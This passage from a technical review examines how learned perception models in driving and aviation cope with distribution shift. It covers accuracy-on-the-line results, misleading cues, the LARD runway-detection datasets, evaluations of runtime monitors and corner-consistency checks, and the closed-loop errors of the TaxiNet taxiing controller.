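The simple forecaster also helps to separate unfamiliar scenes from difficult ones. It receives no map, so a strange road layout can affect it only through the way cars move there. Its final error was lower on the held-out roads, which suggests they were easier, at least in part, though it missed the true path altogether slightly more often. The main models still got worse on these roads, and their percentage rises in error may understate the effect of the unfamiliar layouts. Under the background shift, the rises may instead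 overstate the effect of deleting other road users. The simple forecaster receives no data on other road users, so deleting them could not have hurt it, yet its final error rose by 12%. Perhaps half of the main models' rise of 21 to 27% therefore comes from harder scenes.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, took recorded scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami and bent the road ahead into turns, double turns or ripples, slowing the car where its recorded speed would have been too high for the bend. For each scene and model, they searched for the bend that pushed most of the forecast off the road. Forecasts from LaneGCN, one of three learned models tested, left the road in 1% of the original scenes and 66% of the altered ones. A rule-based model that follows the lane centre stayed on the road in both, so a car could have driven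 these bends. The search picks the worst bend it can find, so 66% is not the share of new roads on which LaneGCN would fail, but the researchers also found failures on real streets, including one in New York. Further training on altered scenes cut the share with off-road forecasts by about 30%. They measured that gain on scenes from the same generator, so it does not show that the training would help with other changes, such as a new type of junction.

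### Why ordinary accuracy often predicts shifted accuracy

The matching order of the models in *ControlledShifts* would not have surprised researchers who study image classifiers. By 2020 they had many training methods that were supposed to make models robust, and few consistent comparisons. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed to judge a method by what it adds beyond ordinary accuracy. If acc is a model's accuracy on familiar data, acc′ its accuracy on shifted data, and β(acc) the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc usually reach, then

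effective robustness = acc′ − β(acc).

*Relative robustness* is the change in shifted accuracy, acc′, that a method brings. Suppose a method raises shifted accuracy from 60% to 65%, but also raises familiar accuracy to a level at which ordinary models have a shifted accuracy of 65%. The method has a relative robustness of five points but an effective robustness of zero. Few of the 204 models compared gained on both measures, and none gained much on both.

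Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, reran specialized methods under equal conditions on seven image datasets and found that careful ordinary training matched the best of them. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, extended such tests to new hospitals, regions and camera sites. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports, in its survey of benchmarks, that large gaps remained on WILDS even for methods that did well on synthetic tasks.

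Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. After a standard rescaling of both axes, the points often fell on a nearly straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models on one remake of a small-image test set, and for 98% on satellite images from later years. Models on the line lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount, and the models that did better on familiar data nearly always did better on shifted data.

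Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why. Two classes of examples scatter around opposite centres, μ and −μ, in d dimensions, with spread σ. A linear classifier projects each example onto a direction θ of length one and guesses the class from the sign. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Now let the shift multiply the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also move the centres by β in a random direction Δ (the opposite way for the second class). Putting the new centres and spread into the same expression gives

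Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ.

The first term is the same straight line for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's direction lines up with the shift. In many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the second term is nearly zero. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar examples has about 87.5% accuracy on shifted ones, and one with 90% accuracy falls to 81.5%.

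The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models learned and the noise in the data keeps its shape. A straight line explained only 44% of the variation when plain random noise was added to small photographs, but 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs themselves. Miller and colleagues found no line on Camelyon17, in which models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from training. Models that scored 95% on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on the new one. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. For a developer handing a model over to an unfamiliar site, this result is at least as relevant as the straight lines found on other tests.

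### How misleading cues break the relation

The second term in the equation is no longer small when a shift affects something the model relies on. Suppose that a true cue puts each class centre one standard deviation from the midpoint, and that a misleading cue, correlated with the true one in the training data, adds 0.75 standard deviations in a perpendicular direction. The most accurate linear classifier gives the two cues weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and is right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier that ignores the misleading cue. If the misleading cue reverses at a new site, the first classifier's accuracy drops to 64% and the second's stays at 84%. If the misleading cue only loses half its strength, the first classifier is still slightly ahead, at 85%, so a test at that site would not reveal the danger of relying on that cue.

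Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) that a test can expose reliance on a misleading cue if the cue reverses or becomes weak enough in the held-out data. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), the same group and Weng proved that accuracy on the line disappears when this condition holds, and found that most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show the line. These benchmarks are therefore poor tests of whether a model depends on cues that may fail. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that looks for the tube will miss untreated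 patients.

An aviation safety claim concerns rare failures, which can all fall in the small part of the traffic where a correlation is wrong, even if it holds across a realistic test set as a whole. One could argue that such a correlation isn't misleading and that using it is good prediction, which may be reasonable for a service judged on its average performance.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched the shifted test data for examples on which models with better accuracy on familiar data did worse. In a set of 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation across models between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, it was −0.60. The subset was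 much smaller in some other datasets, including one of drawings and photographs where it was only about 6% of the test data.

A search for bad subsets will tend to find some by luck. To guard against this, the researchers searched with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. The pattern held even when the two groups had entirely different architectures, though its strength changed. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost none, so the bad subsets are not simply hard images. Picking the images furthest from the training data, as measured by a general-purpose image model, did not find the bad subsets either. In aviation, distance from the training data predicted error well in the fuel-flow study, but it may still miss an input that looks ordinary and contains a familiar cue with a different meaning.

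Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, also found several real datasets in which models with better familiar accuracy had worse shifted accuracy. They noted that developers who choose models by familiar accuracy will then never pick the ones with the best shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make shifted accuracy fall as familiar accuracy rises.

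### Whether gains carry over from one shift to another

Accuracy on the line relates a model's accuracy on familiar data to its accuracy under a shift. A developer whose model does well at held-out airports also wants to know whether that result predicts performance under a different shift. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied this with language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on one dataset and, during training, repeatedly tested it on seven others. For each shifted test, they predicted the model's accuracy from its accuracy on familiar data at the same point in training and kept the remainder, the difference between actual and predicted accuracy. They then correlated the remainders from pairs of tests.

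Robustness on one held-out test did not consistently predict robustness on another. Scores on two tests could rise and fall together for one model and move in opposite directions for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The largest models had the highest raw scores on most of the tests, which alone would have suggested a clearer pattern, but one of them scored 86% on one shifted test and 50%, no better than guessing, on another. The work covers one task and two model families, trained on at most 128 examples each. On several tests some models stayed close to guessing throughout, so part of the inconsistency may be noise.

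*Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) compares how models rank on several kinds of shift when they pick out expressions of time from text. Most of the rankings agree moderately or strongly, but the models that did well on one large change of subject matter tended to do worse elsewhere. These rankings do not remove the effect of general ability, as Boglioni and colleagues did. The two results are compatible if good models do well on nearly every test, while the extra robustness a model shows on one test is mostly specific to that test. The matching order of final errors in *ControlledShifts* fits this explanation, though five models are too few to establish it.

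The kind of shift matters too. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and correct answer changes after training. Across five training runs, the size of that change was a good predictor of a model's worst-group accuracy afterward, but the model's worst-group accuracy on familiar data was not. For this kind of shift, a developer would learn more from measuring how the new site differs than from further improving accuracy on familiar data.

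### From a held-out test to a new airport

If a revised forecaster has a lower error than its predecessor at several airports left out of training, the two should also be compared on new days at the training airports. If the revised model improved there by as much as its gain at the new airports would predict, it is probably better in general, and the gain should carry over to another airport unless a cue it relies on fails there. If it improved only at the held-out airports, it may have learned something useful about unfamiliar layouts, but the language-model results give little reason to expect that this will help with unfamiliar traffic or procedures.

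A held-out test exposes an unreliable cue only if the cue fails at the airports the developer held out. If crews at all the training airports slow down early when they intend to stop at a hold line, a model could learn to predict runway crossings from speed alone. It would still do well at a held-out airport where crews have the same habit. At an airport where crews brake late, it would predict crossings that never happen, and at one where crews approach the line slowly before crossing, it would miss real ones. All ten Amelia-10 airports follow the same national rules, so holding some of them out may test few differences of this kind.

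Adding more airports to the training data helps only if some of them break a misleading pattern that the others share. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this with artificially coloured handwritten digits. Colour was correlated with the correct label in two groups of images, and the correlation was reversed in a third. Models trained on the first two groups did well on them and badly on the third. Adding another group with the original correlation left accuracy on the worst group far below typical accuracy, while adding one with the reversed correlation made the gap much smaller. Developers of airport systems would do well to choose sites with different taxi procedures and runway use, and to keep at least one unusual site for testing.

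The measure used in the safety claim, such as missed runway crossings, also has to improve, because final error and collision rate moved in opposite directions under two of the three driving shifts.

A single good result can also be luck. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing on several held-out domains instead of one. A developer who tests at several airports should report each one separately, since an average would have hidden the doubling of error at New Orleans, and should train each model several times to see how much its error varies by chance. As with any test set, the developer should not use these airports to choose between versions of a model.

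## LARD: a runway detector and the monitors that try to catch its errors

Some errors will remain however carefully a developer chooses training and test sites. One response is a *runtime monitor*, a check during operation that can reject a model's input or output. After a rejection, the aircraft relies on a *fallback*, such as satellite navigation or the pilot's view of the runway. A monitor is useful only if it rejects many wrong answers and few right ones. Researchers have measured both on the public LARD runway images, using a detector tested on runways absent from its training data.

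### How the images are made and divided

Ducoffe and colleagues made the original LARD images with Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery laid over terrain. Someone marks the four corners of a runway once, and a program calculates where they fall in an image rendered from any aircraft position. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, about 450 per runway. The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, plus 103 hand-labelled frames from videos of real landings.

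Producing those 450 views of a runway takes little more work than producing one, but they are so alike that splitting them randomly between training and validation makes a detector look better than it is. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) trained a YOLO detector, a fast network that finds objects in a single pass, on 80% of the LARD training images. They validated it on the other 20%, apparently without keeping the runways in the two sets separate. Its average precision, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.97. A LARD 2.0 detector tested at airports missing from its training data scored 0.70 on the same measure. The split doesn't account for the whole difference, because the LARD 2.0 task was also harder in other ways, with several runways in many images, but the 0.97 is still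 a poor guide to performance at a new airport.

Dario and colleagues did separate the runways. They also removed the training images taken from outside the approach cone, which left 7,868 of 12,212, the 64% mentioned earlier. It is surprising that so few remained, because Ducoffe and colleagues had defined this cone for the dataset. The likely reason is that the generator places the aircraft by starting from the middle of each permitted range and adding bell-shaped random noise, which can go past the limits. An image is outside the cone if any of six quantities is out of range: the distance, two path angles, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Even if each stayed in range 93% of the time, independently of the others, all six would do so in only 0.93⁶, or 65%, of images. After the filtering, Dario and colleagues had 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five runways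 for validation.

In LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues draw positions uniformly within the permitted ranges, which largely avoids the overshoot. But airliners mostly fly near the middle of the cone, so an average over these images gives the edges more weight than real landings would.

The new version also covers busier airports. The original labelled one runway per image, although airports with two or more runways handle about 80% of commercial traffic. LARD 2.0 covers about 980 runways at 260 airports, with images from Google Earth, ArcGIS, Bing Maps and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. The plan was to generate 30 images per runway from each source, or nearly 150,000 in total. About 110,000 remained after quality control, which removed views from inside hillsides and runways with missing or badly degraded markings. Real runways can also have worn markings, and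 the cleaned dataset probably contains few examples of them.

Accurate labels took more work than before because public databases often place runway corners several metres from their true position, and the five sources disagree with one another by similar amounts. Bougacha and colleagues trained another detector on 500 hand-labelled images to find the threshold stripes from above. They used it to correct the corners separately for each source, so the labels for testing a learned runway detector depend partly on another learned detector.

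One experiment with the new labels tested whether a detector learns the limits of its design domain. The researchers trained a detector only on runways whose approach cone contained the aircraft. They then tested it on 8,178 runways just outside the limits, and it found 4,632 (57%). A detector trained on both kinds of runway found 95%. Training only on in-domain runways did not teach the first detector to ignore runways outside the domain, so the system needs a separate check on whether it is inside its design domain.

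Bougacha and colleagues also trained eleven detectors: one on each of the five sources alone, one on each set of four, and one on all five together. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both lay flat satellite pictures over terrain, worked well on each other's images and less well on the 3D renderings. Google Earth, which combines satellite pictures with 3D buildings, was the best single source. The detectors trained on four sources came close to the one trained on all five, even on the source left out of their training. This is encouraging if a real camera is treated as a sixth source, but LARD 2.0 has no real footage to test the idea.

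### From synthetic images to real ones

A detector trained only on X-Plane did poorly on the other four synthetic sources, but *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found that training on X-Plane images worked about as well as training on real ones when the detector was tested on real images. The study used 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports for training, generated 10,000 X-Plane images from 199 airports, and tested on 200 real daytime images from eight other airports. Average precision was 0.586 with the real training images, 0.590 with synthetic daytime images, and 0.653 with a mix of the two.

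Synthetic training probably tied with real training because the number of synthetic images made up for their lack of realism, at least against a small and repetitive real set. The synthetic set was ten times larger and covered ten times as many airports, and the network had already been trained on ordinary photographs. The tie therefore does not mean that the two kinds of image are equally good. Some of the real labels were also wrong, because a program computed them from satellite-navigation positions and could not account for a cloud in front of the runway.

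Chigot and colleagues then replaced half of the synthetic images with night scenes and added a test on 200 real night images from the same eight airports. None of the detectors was trained on real night images. For the last row of the table, the researchers added a term to the training objective that favors similar representations of real and synthetic runways.

| Training images | Real daytime test | Real night test |
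|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 0.586 | 0.152 |
| Synthetic, half of them at night | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Both, mixed | 0.668 | 0.434 |
| Both, with similar representations rewarded | 0.675 | 0.438 |

At night a runway is mostly a pattern of lights, and the detector trained on real daytime images nearly failed. Training on synthetic night images almost tripled the score. Adding real daytime images to the synthetic ones improved detection by day but made no difference at night. Night scores were still far below daytime ones, perhaps partly because the night training images were synthetic and partly because runways are harder to find in the dark. Training a detector on real night images would help separate these two causes.

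Mixed test sets can hide this gap. Zouzou and colleagues tested on LARD's real and synthetic images together and reported one score per model, which was 0.969 for YOLOv5, their best-known model. Real images make up only 4% of that test set, so a detector could miss every real runway and still find 96% of the runways. The second stage of the landing system also needs a crop that contains the whole runway. When the researchers counted only boxes that fully enclosed it, YOLOv5's score fell to 0.008. Enlarging each box by a margin computed from past errors, a method called conformal prediction, raised it to 0.57.

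Larger collections of real images exist inside companies. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO*, Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn (2026) trained a detector on 6,730 real images of 230 approaches at 95 airports, from a proprietary Airbus dataset. No airport appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. They did not use LARD because it has no partly visible runways, which are common just before landing, when the near corners leave the image. Only 77.7% of their test images showed three or more corners, so their detector also finds the runway's four edges and centreline. Every test image showed at least three of these five lines. They have yet to measure whether the lines make the aircraft's estimated position more accurate.

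### Three monitors on one detector

Dario and colleagues ran a small YOLO detector on LARD's 2,212 synthetic test images, leaving out the real ones. Each image contains one labelled runway. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. It was wrong on 20.2% of images.

The 2,212 images show only 79 runways, about 28 views of each. If errors were independent across images, the 20.2% would be uncertain by about two percentage points either way. If the detector instead failed on every view of some runways and none of the others, the sample would effectively be 79 trials, and the uncertainty would be about nine points either way.

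The three monitors operate in sequence:

- The first checks flight geometry. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the approach cone and rejects any image taken from outside.
- The second checks image statistics. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects an image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
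- The third checks the detector's internal activations, the numbers in the layer just before its output. During development, the researchers collected these numbers for correct detections, sorted them into groups and recorded the range of values in each group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection whose activations fall outside the ranges of every group.

The geometry monitor needs a position from another instrument, such as a satellite receiver. In the experiment, it had the exact position from which the image was rendered. An aircraft that uses its camera because satellite navigation has failed would have to run this check with a less accurate position estimate or do without it.

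Two scores describe a monitor's effect. *Residual hazard* is the share of all images on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer. *Availability cost* is the share of all images on which the detector is right and the monitor rejects the answer. With all three monitors, residual hazard fell from 0.202 to 0.105, and availability cost was 0.311.

Halving the hazard sounds like a large improvement, but both scores are shares of all images, including the rejected ones. A landing system uses only the answers that the monitors accept. The detector was right on 79.8% of images, and the monitors rejected 31.1 points of these, leaving 48.7%. Adding the wrong answers that they accepted gives the share of images accepted:

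accepted = 0.487 + 0.105 = 0.592

wrong among accepted = 0.105 / 0.592 = 0.177.

An accepted answer is therefore wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without a monitor. Most of the fall in residual hazard comes from using the detector less often. Rejecting the same 40.8% of images at random would still have reduced residual hazard to 0.120.

The same calculation for the other combinations shows which monitors do the useful work. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

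| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% | – |
| Flight geometry | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% | 22% |
| Image statistics | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% | 21% |
| Internal activations | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% | 38% |
| Geometry and activations | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% | 27% |
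| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% | 24% |

If a monitor rejected images at random, 20.2% of its rejections would be wrong answers. The figures for the geometry and image-statistics monitors were 22% and 21%, and with fewer than 500 rejections each, differences that small could be chance. Only the activations monitor was clearly better than random at picking out errors. Used alone, it accepted 50% more images than all three monitors together, with almost the same accuracy on accepted answers. Adding image statistics to the other two monitors did not improve that accuracy.

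Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because together the three reject almost as many errors as the sum of what each rejects alone. The totals are that close, but three independent random filters, each rejecting the same share of errors as one of the monitors, would together have rejected slightly more. The small overlap between the monitors is therefore not evidence that each detects a different kind of failure.

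The geometry monitor is meant to keep the detector inside the conditions for which a safety claim holds, so it is unfair to judge it purely by how well it predicts errors. Outside those conditions, a correct detection is only luck. If we exclude the 20.5% of test images outside the cone for that reason, the detector alone was wrong on 19.6% of the rest. The other two monitors reduced this error rate to 17.7%, but rejected correct answers on 19% of the images inside the cone. That trade-off is somewhat better than before but still poor.

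A misplaced box is also more dangerous than a missing one, because it could give the landing system a false position to follow. The published precision and recall give a rough idea of how many errors were of each kind. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were right, which implies about 484 missed runways and 260 wrong boxes. Since each image has one runway, at least about 220 of the misses must have come with no box at all. (The recall implies errors on 21.9% of images, slightly more than the stated 20.2%, so the figures probably come from different settings.) The share of accepted answers that would mislead the system may therefore be well below 17.7%. A safety analysis would need to count the two kinds of error separately, because the permitted rate for misleading positions differs from the rate for loss of the function.

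### When the images themselves are degraded

A second experiment suited the image-statistics monitor much better. Dario and colleagues degraded the test images with extra brightness, defocus, fog, frosted-glass blur and random noise, each at three strengths. None of these changes the aircraft's position, so the geometry monitor cannot detect them.

With the mildest random noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of images, and the image-statistics monitor rejected all of them. But it also rejected almost all of the correct answers (67.9% of images, out of 68.1%). At the middle brightness setting, the detector was wrong on 45.1% of images and the monitor let through errors on only 0.5% of images, but it accepted fewer than 2% of images overall, so in both cases the detector was effectively switched off.

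Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such degradation is rare. That is probably true of a broken camera, but fog tends to last for the whole approach and affect every aircraft landing at that airport. In medium fog, the detector was still right on 74% of images, but the monitor rejected 79% of all the images. The monitor also failed to select the images the detector handled better, since the detector was wrong on 29% of those it accepted, slightly more than the 26% error rate across all medium-fog images.

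The frosted-glass blur, which could plausibly represent ice or dirt on a window, is more worrying. At medium strength, it almost doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, yet the image-statistics monitor rejected no more images than it had among the undamaged ones. This blur apparently leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges. Adding the activations monitor helped little. Together, the two monitors accepted 67% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 41% of those.

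The activations monitor was also weak on the other degraded images. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, but the monitor rejected these errors on fewer than 5% of all images. The monitor uses activations from the same network that produces the wrong answers, so damage that disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. It had been the best of the three on ordinary images, so a developer who ranked the monitors on clean images alone would have kept the one that was least useful under heavy noise.

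Dario and colleagues say that the availability they achieved is insufficient for safety-critical use. Each of their monitors is a simple example of its type, so more advanced designs may do better. They also evaluated each image separately, whereas a real system could compare successive frames and ignore a box that jumps across the picture.

### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

A monitor can also use information that doesn't come from the network. The runway's true length and width are on record, so the monitor can check whether the four corner positions in an image fit any possible view of that runway. Satellite receivers use the same principle to find a faulty satellite, by taking more measurements than the position calculation needs and checking that they all agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin,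 Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to runway corners.

Their network gives each corner a position μ_k and an uncertainty σ_k, the typical size of the error it expects, in pixels. Ordinary geometry gives π_k(p), the place where corner k would appear if the aircraft had position and attitude p. A program then searches for the p that makes the mismatch

S(p) = Σ ‖(π_k(p) − μ_k) / σ_k‖², summed over k = 1 … 4,

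as small as possible. Dividing by σ_k means that a two-pixel disagreement counts heavily for a corner the network placed with confidence and lightly for one it marked as doubtful.

The four corners each have a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, giving eight numbers. Position and attitude together have six unknowns, so two numbers are left over to check whether the corners are consistent with each other. If the corner errors are independent, bell-shaped and of the predicted size, the smallest mismatch follows a known distribution (chi-squared with two degrees of freedom), and the chance that it exceeds a value t is e^(−t/2). A developer who will tolerate one false alarm in a thousand images sets t at 13.8.

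The false-alarm rate depends on how accurate the predicted uncertainties are. Valentin and colleagues found their uncertainties slightly too small and suggest increasing them by about 20%. If actual errors were 20% larger than predicted, the mismatch would grow by a factor of 1.44, and the threshold of 13.8 would give about eight false alarms per thousand instead of one. Uncertainties that are too large cause fewer false alarms but leave more faults undetected.

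The researchers tested the check on a failure they had seen in practice, in which the network puts the far end of the runway much too close. They moved the far corners 184 metres from their true positions in every validation image and recalculated the mismatch. The altered cases were clearly separate from the normal ones, whose mismatches closely followed the predicted distribution. This is good evidence that the check can catch one large fault, but it doesn't show how small an error the check can detect or how many of the network's own mistakes it would reject.

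The check misses some errors no matter how large they are. If all four detected corners shift together, a different aircraft position or attitude may fit the new picture perfectly, and the mismatch stays near zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated, and is useless if they are perfectly correlated. Haze or a misaligned camera could plausibly cause such errors. The check could also pass if the detector chose the wrong one of two parallel runways of equal size, because the corners would be accurate even though the aircraft would be lined up with the wrong runway.

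The check also needs all four corners, or other features in their place. Three corners give only six numbers for six unknowns, so a wrong position can fit them exactly. In the Airbus images, more than a fifth showed fewer than three corners, and some of the others must have shown exactly three. A check that uses only corners would therefore often be unavailable close to the ground, where an error matters most. The extra lines that Fritsch and colleagues detect might restore the check, but they haven't yet tried this.

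The average corner error in this work was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. Two features of the experiment probably lowered the error. The researchers split the LARD training images at random, so the validation images may well show runways that were also used for training. They also cropped each image around the runway's known position, which in effect assumes that the first-stage detector works.

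### Monitoring the network's internal features

In their 2026 interpretability paper, Valentin and colleagues used LARD 2.0 and a different network. The average corner error was 1.6 pixels on training images and 4.4 on test images. The median on test images was 1.9, so nearly half of them had errors of around two pixels or more, enough to shift the position estimate by hundreds of metres. They also propose monitoring what the network has found in an image before it computes the corners.

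The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers looked for recurring patterns among them. Their method, *dictionary learning*, finds 512 patterns, called atoms, and approximates the description of each patch as a sum of only eight of them. The runway features and appearance features described earlier are atoms.

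The researchers sorted the atoms without relying on human judgement by comparing how often each one was active in images from four of the LARD 2.0 sources. The sources share runway structure but differ in rendering style, so the researchers labelled the half of the atoms whose activity varied least across sources "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". About 82% of the weight in the final corner calculation fell on contentful atoms, which they offer as evidence that the network relies on the runway itself.

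The paper also reports training the same network from scratch, without first training it on general images. This version placed 80% of its weight on contentful atoms, practically the same share as the pretrained network, but its average test error was 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4. The share of weight on runway features therefore did not distinguish the better network from a considerably worse one. The sorting also cannot identify a misleading cue shared by all four sources, such as clear skies.

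The monitor adds up points for the atoms active in an image and rejects the image if the total is too low. An active atom can only raise the total, so an image with no recognisable runway features is rejected by default. The fitting procedure kept about 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those were contentful. The researchers tested the monitor on crops from LARD 2.0 images, some containing the runway and others with all four runway corners outside the crop. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96.

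AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots the share of good images accepted against the share of bad images accepted as the threshold moves. The area has a simple meaning. If one picks a runway crop and a crop without a runway at random, it is the probability that the runway crop has the higher score:

AUROC = P(score of a runway crop > score of a crop without one).

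A useless monitor scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

The share of bad images that the monitor accepts depends on where the developer sets the threshold and on the shape of the two sets of scores, so an AUROC of 0.96 does not mean that it accepts 4% of them. If both sets are bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.96 puts their averages about 2.5 standard deviations apart. With a threshold that rejects 5% of good images, the monitor would then accept 20% of bad ones. With a threshold that rejects only 1% of good images, it would accept 44%. If the scores had other shapes, the monitor could accept almost no bad images at the same AUROC.

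A miss rate would still not give the number of wrong answers per flight, which also depends on how often bad images occur. The artificial test is little help in estimating how often they occur in flight, since the researchers chose how many crops without a runway to make.

The larger difficulty is that the test counts crops with no runway as the bad images. These are obvious failures, which the first-stage detector might already have caused or prevented. Large corner errors also occur on images that contain a runway, where the runway atoms may all be active even though the corners are four pixels out. Valentin and colleagues have not yet tested the monitor on such errors. They could count images with corner errors above two pixels as bad, choose a threshold, and report the residual hazard and loss of availability at airports absent from training.

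## TaxiNet: when camera errors steer an aircraft off the centreline

The LARD experiments treat each image separately, but when a camera steers an aircraft, an error on one image moves the aircraft and so changes where the next image is taken from. In such a *closed loop*, errors can build up or cancel out, so a network's error rate on separate images is a poor guide to whether the aircraft will stay on the runway. A much-studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The main studies date from 2020 to 2023, and most used a flight simulator.

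### From camera image to steering angle

A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, p, in metres, and the angle between its heading and the runway, θ, in degrees. A fixed rule then converts the two estimates into a steering angle φ. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the rule as

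φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

If right is positive, an aircraft two metres to the right of the line and pointing straight ahead steers about 1.5° to the left. The second term straightens the aircraft as it comes back, so that it does not swing across the line. Over a short time Δt, the aircraft then moves according to

p ← p + v · Δt · sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) · Δt · tan φ,

where v is the taxi speed, 5 metres per second, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. With these values, the heading changes each second by about as many degrees as the steering angle. Steering changes the heading first and the position only afterwards, so one bad estimate hardly moves the aircraft sideways.

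### Constant and alternating errors

The table compares two cases. In both, the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and the network always estimates the heading correctly. In the first case, every position estimate is 2 metres too far right. In the second, the estimates are alternately 4 metres too far right and 4 metres too far left. Both cases use the timing given for this benchmark in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), with new steering once a second and motion calculated every 0.05 seconds. The table shows the true heading and position at the end of each second.

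| Second | Constant error: steering | Heading | Position | Alternating error: steering | Heading | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5° | −1.5° | −0.06 m | −3.0° | −3.0° | −0.12 m |
| 2 | −0.8° | −2.3° | −0.22 m | +4.4° | +1.4° | −0.20 m |
| 3 | −0.3° | −2.6° | −0.43 m | −3.4° | −2.0° | −0.22 m |

In the second row of the constant case, for example, the aircraft is really at −0.06 metres, so the estimate is 1.94 metres. The rule then gives −0.74 × 1.94 − 0.44 × (−1.48) = −0.78°.

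With the constant error, the aircraft is 1.7 metres left of the line after ten seconds and settles 2 metres left of it, where the estimated offset is zero and so the rule makes no correction. With the alternating error, the nose swings about 2° each way but the aircraft stays within 0.3 metres of the line. The alternating errors are twice as large on every image, so a test on separate images would rate that network as worse, even though it keeps the aircraft closer to the line. Only the constant error breaks Boeing's main requirement, which was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

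A constant heading error also pushes the aircraft off the centreline. If the heading estimate is always 5° too high, the two terms of the rule balance when the aircraft is 3 metres left of the centreline.

### Searching for images that cause a failure

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained a very small network on simulated images of one runway, shrunk to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. They first made 400 ordinary runs, 100 in each of four cloud conditions, with the aircraft starting up to 5 metres off the centreline and up to 20° off heading. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and 1.02 metres at most.

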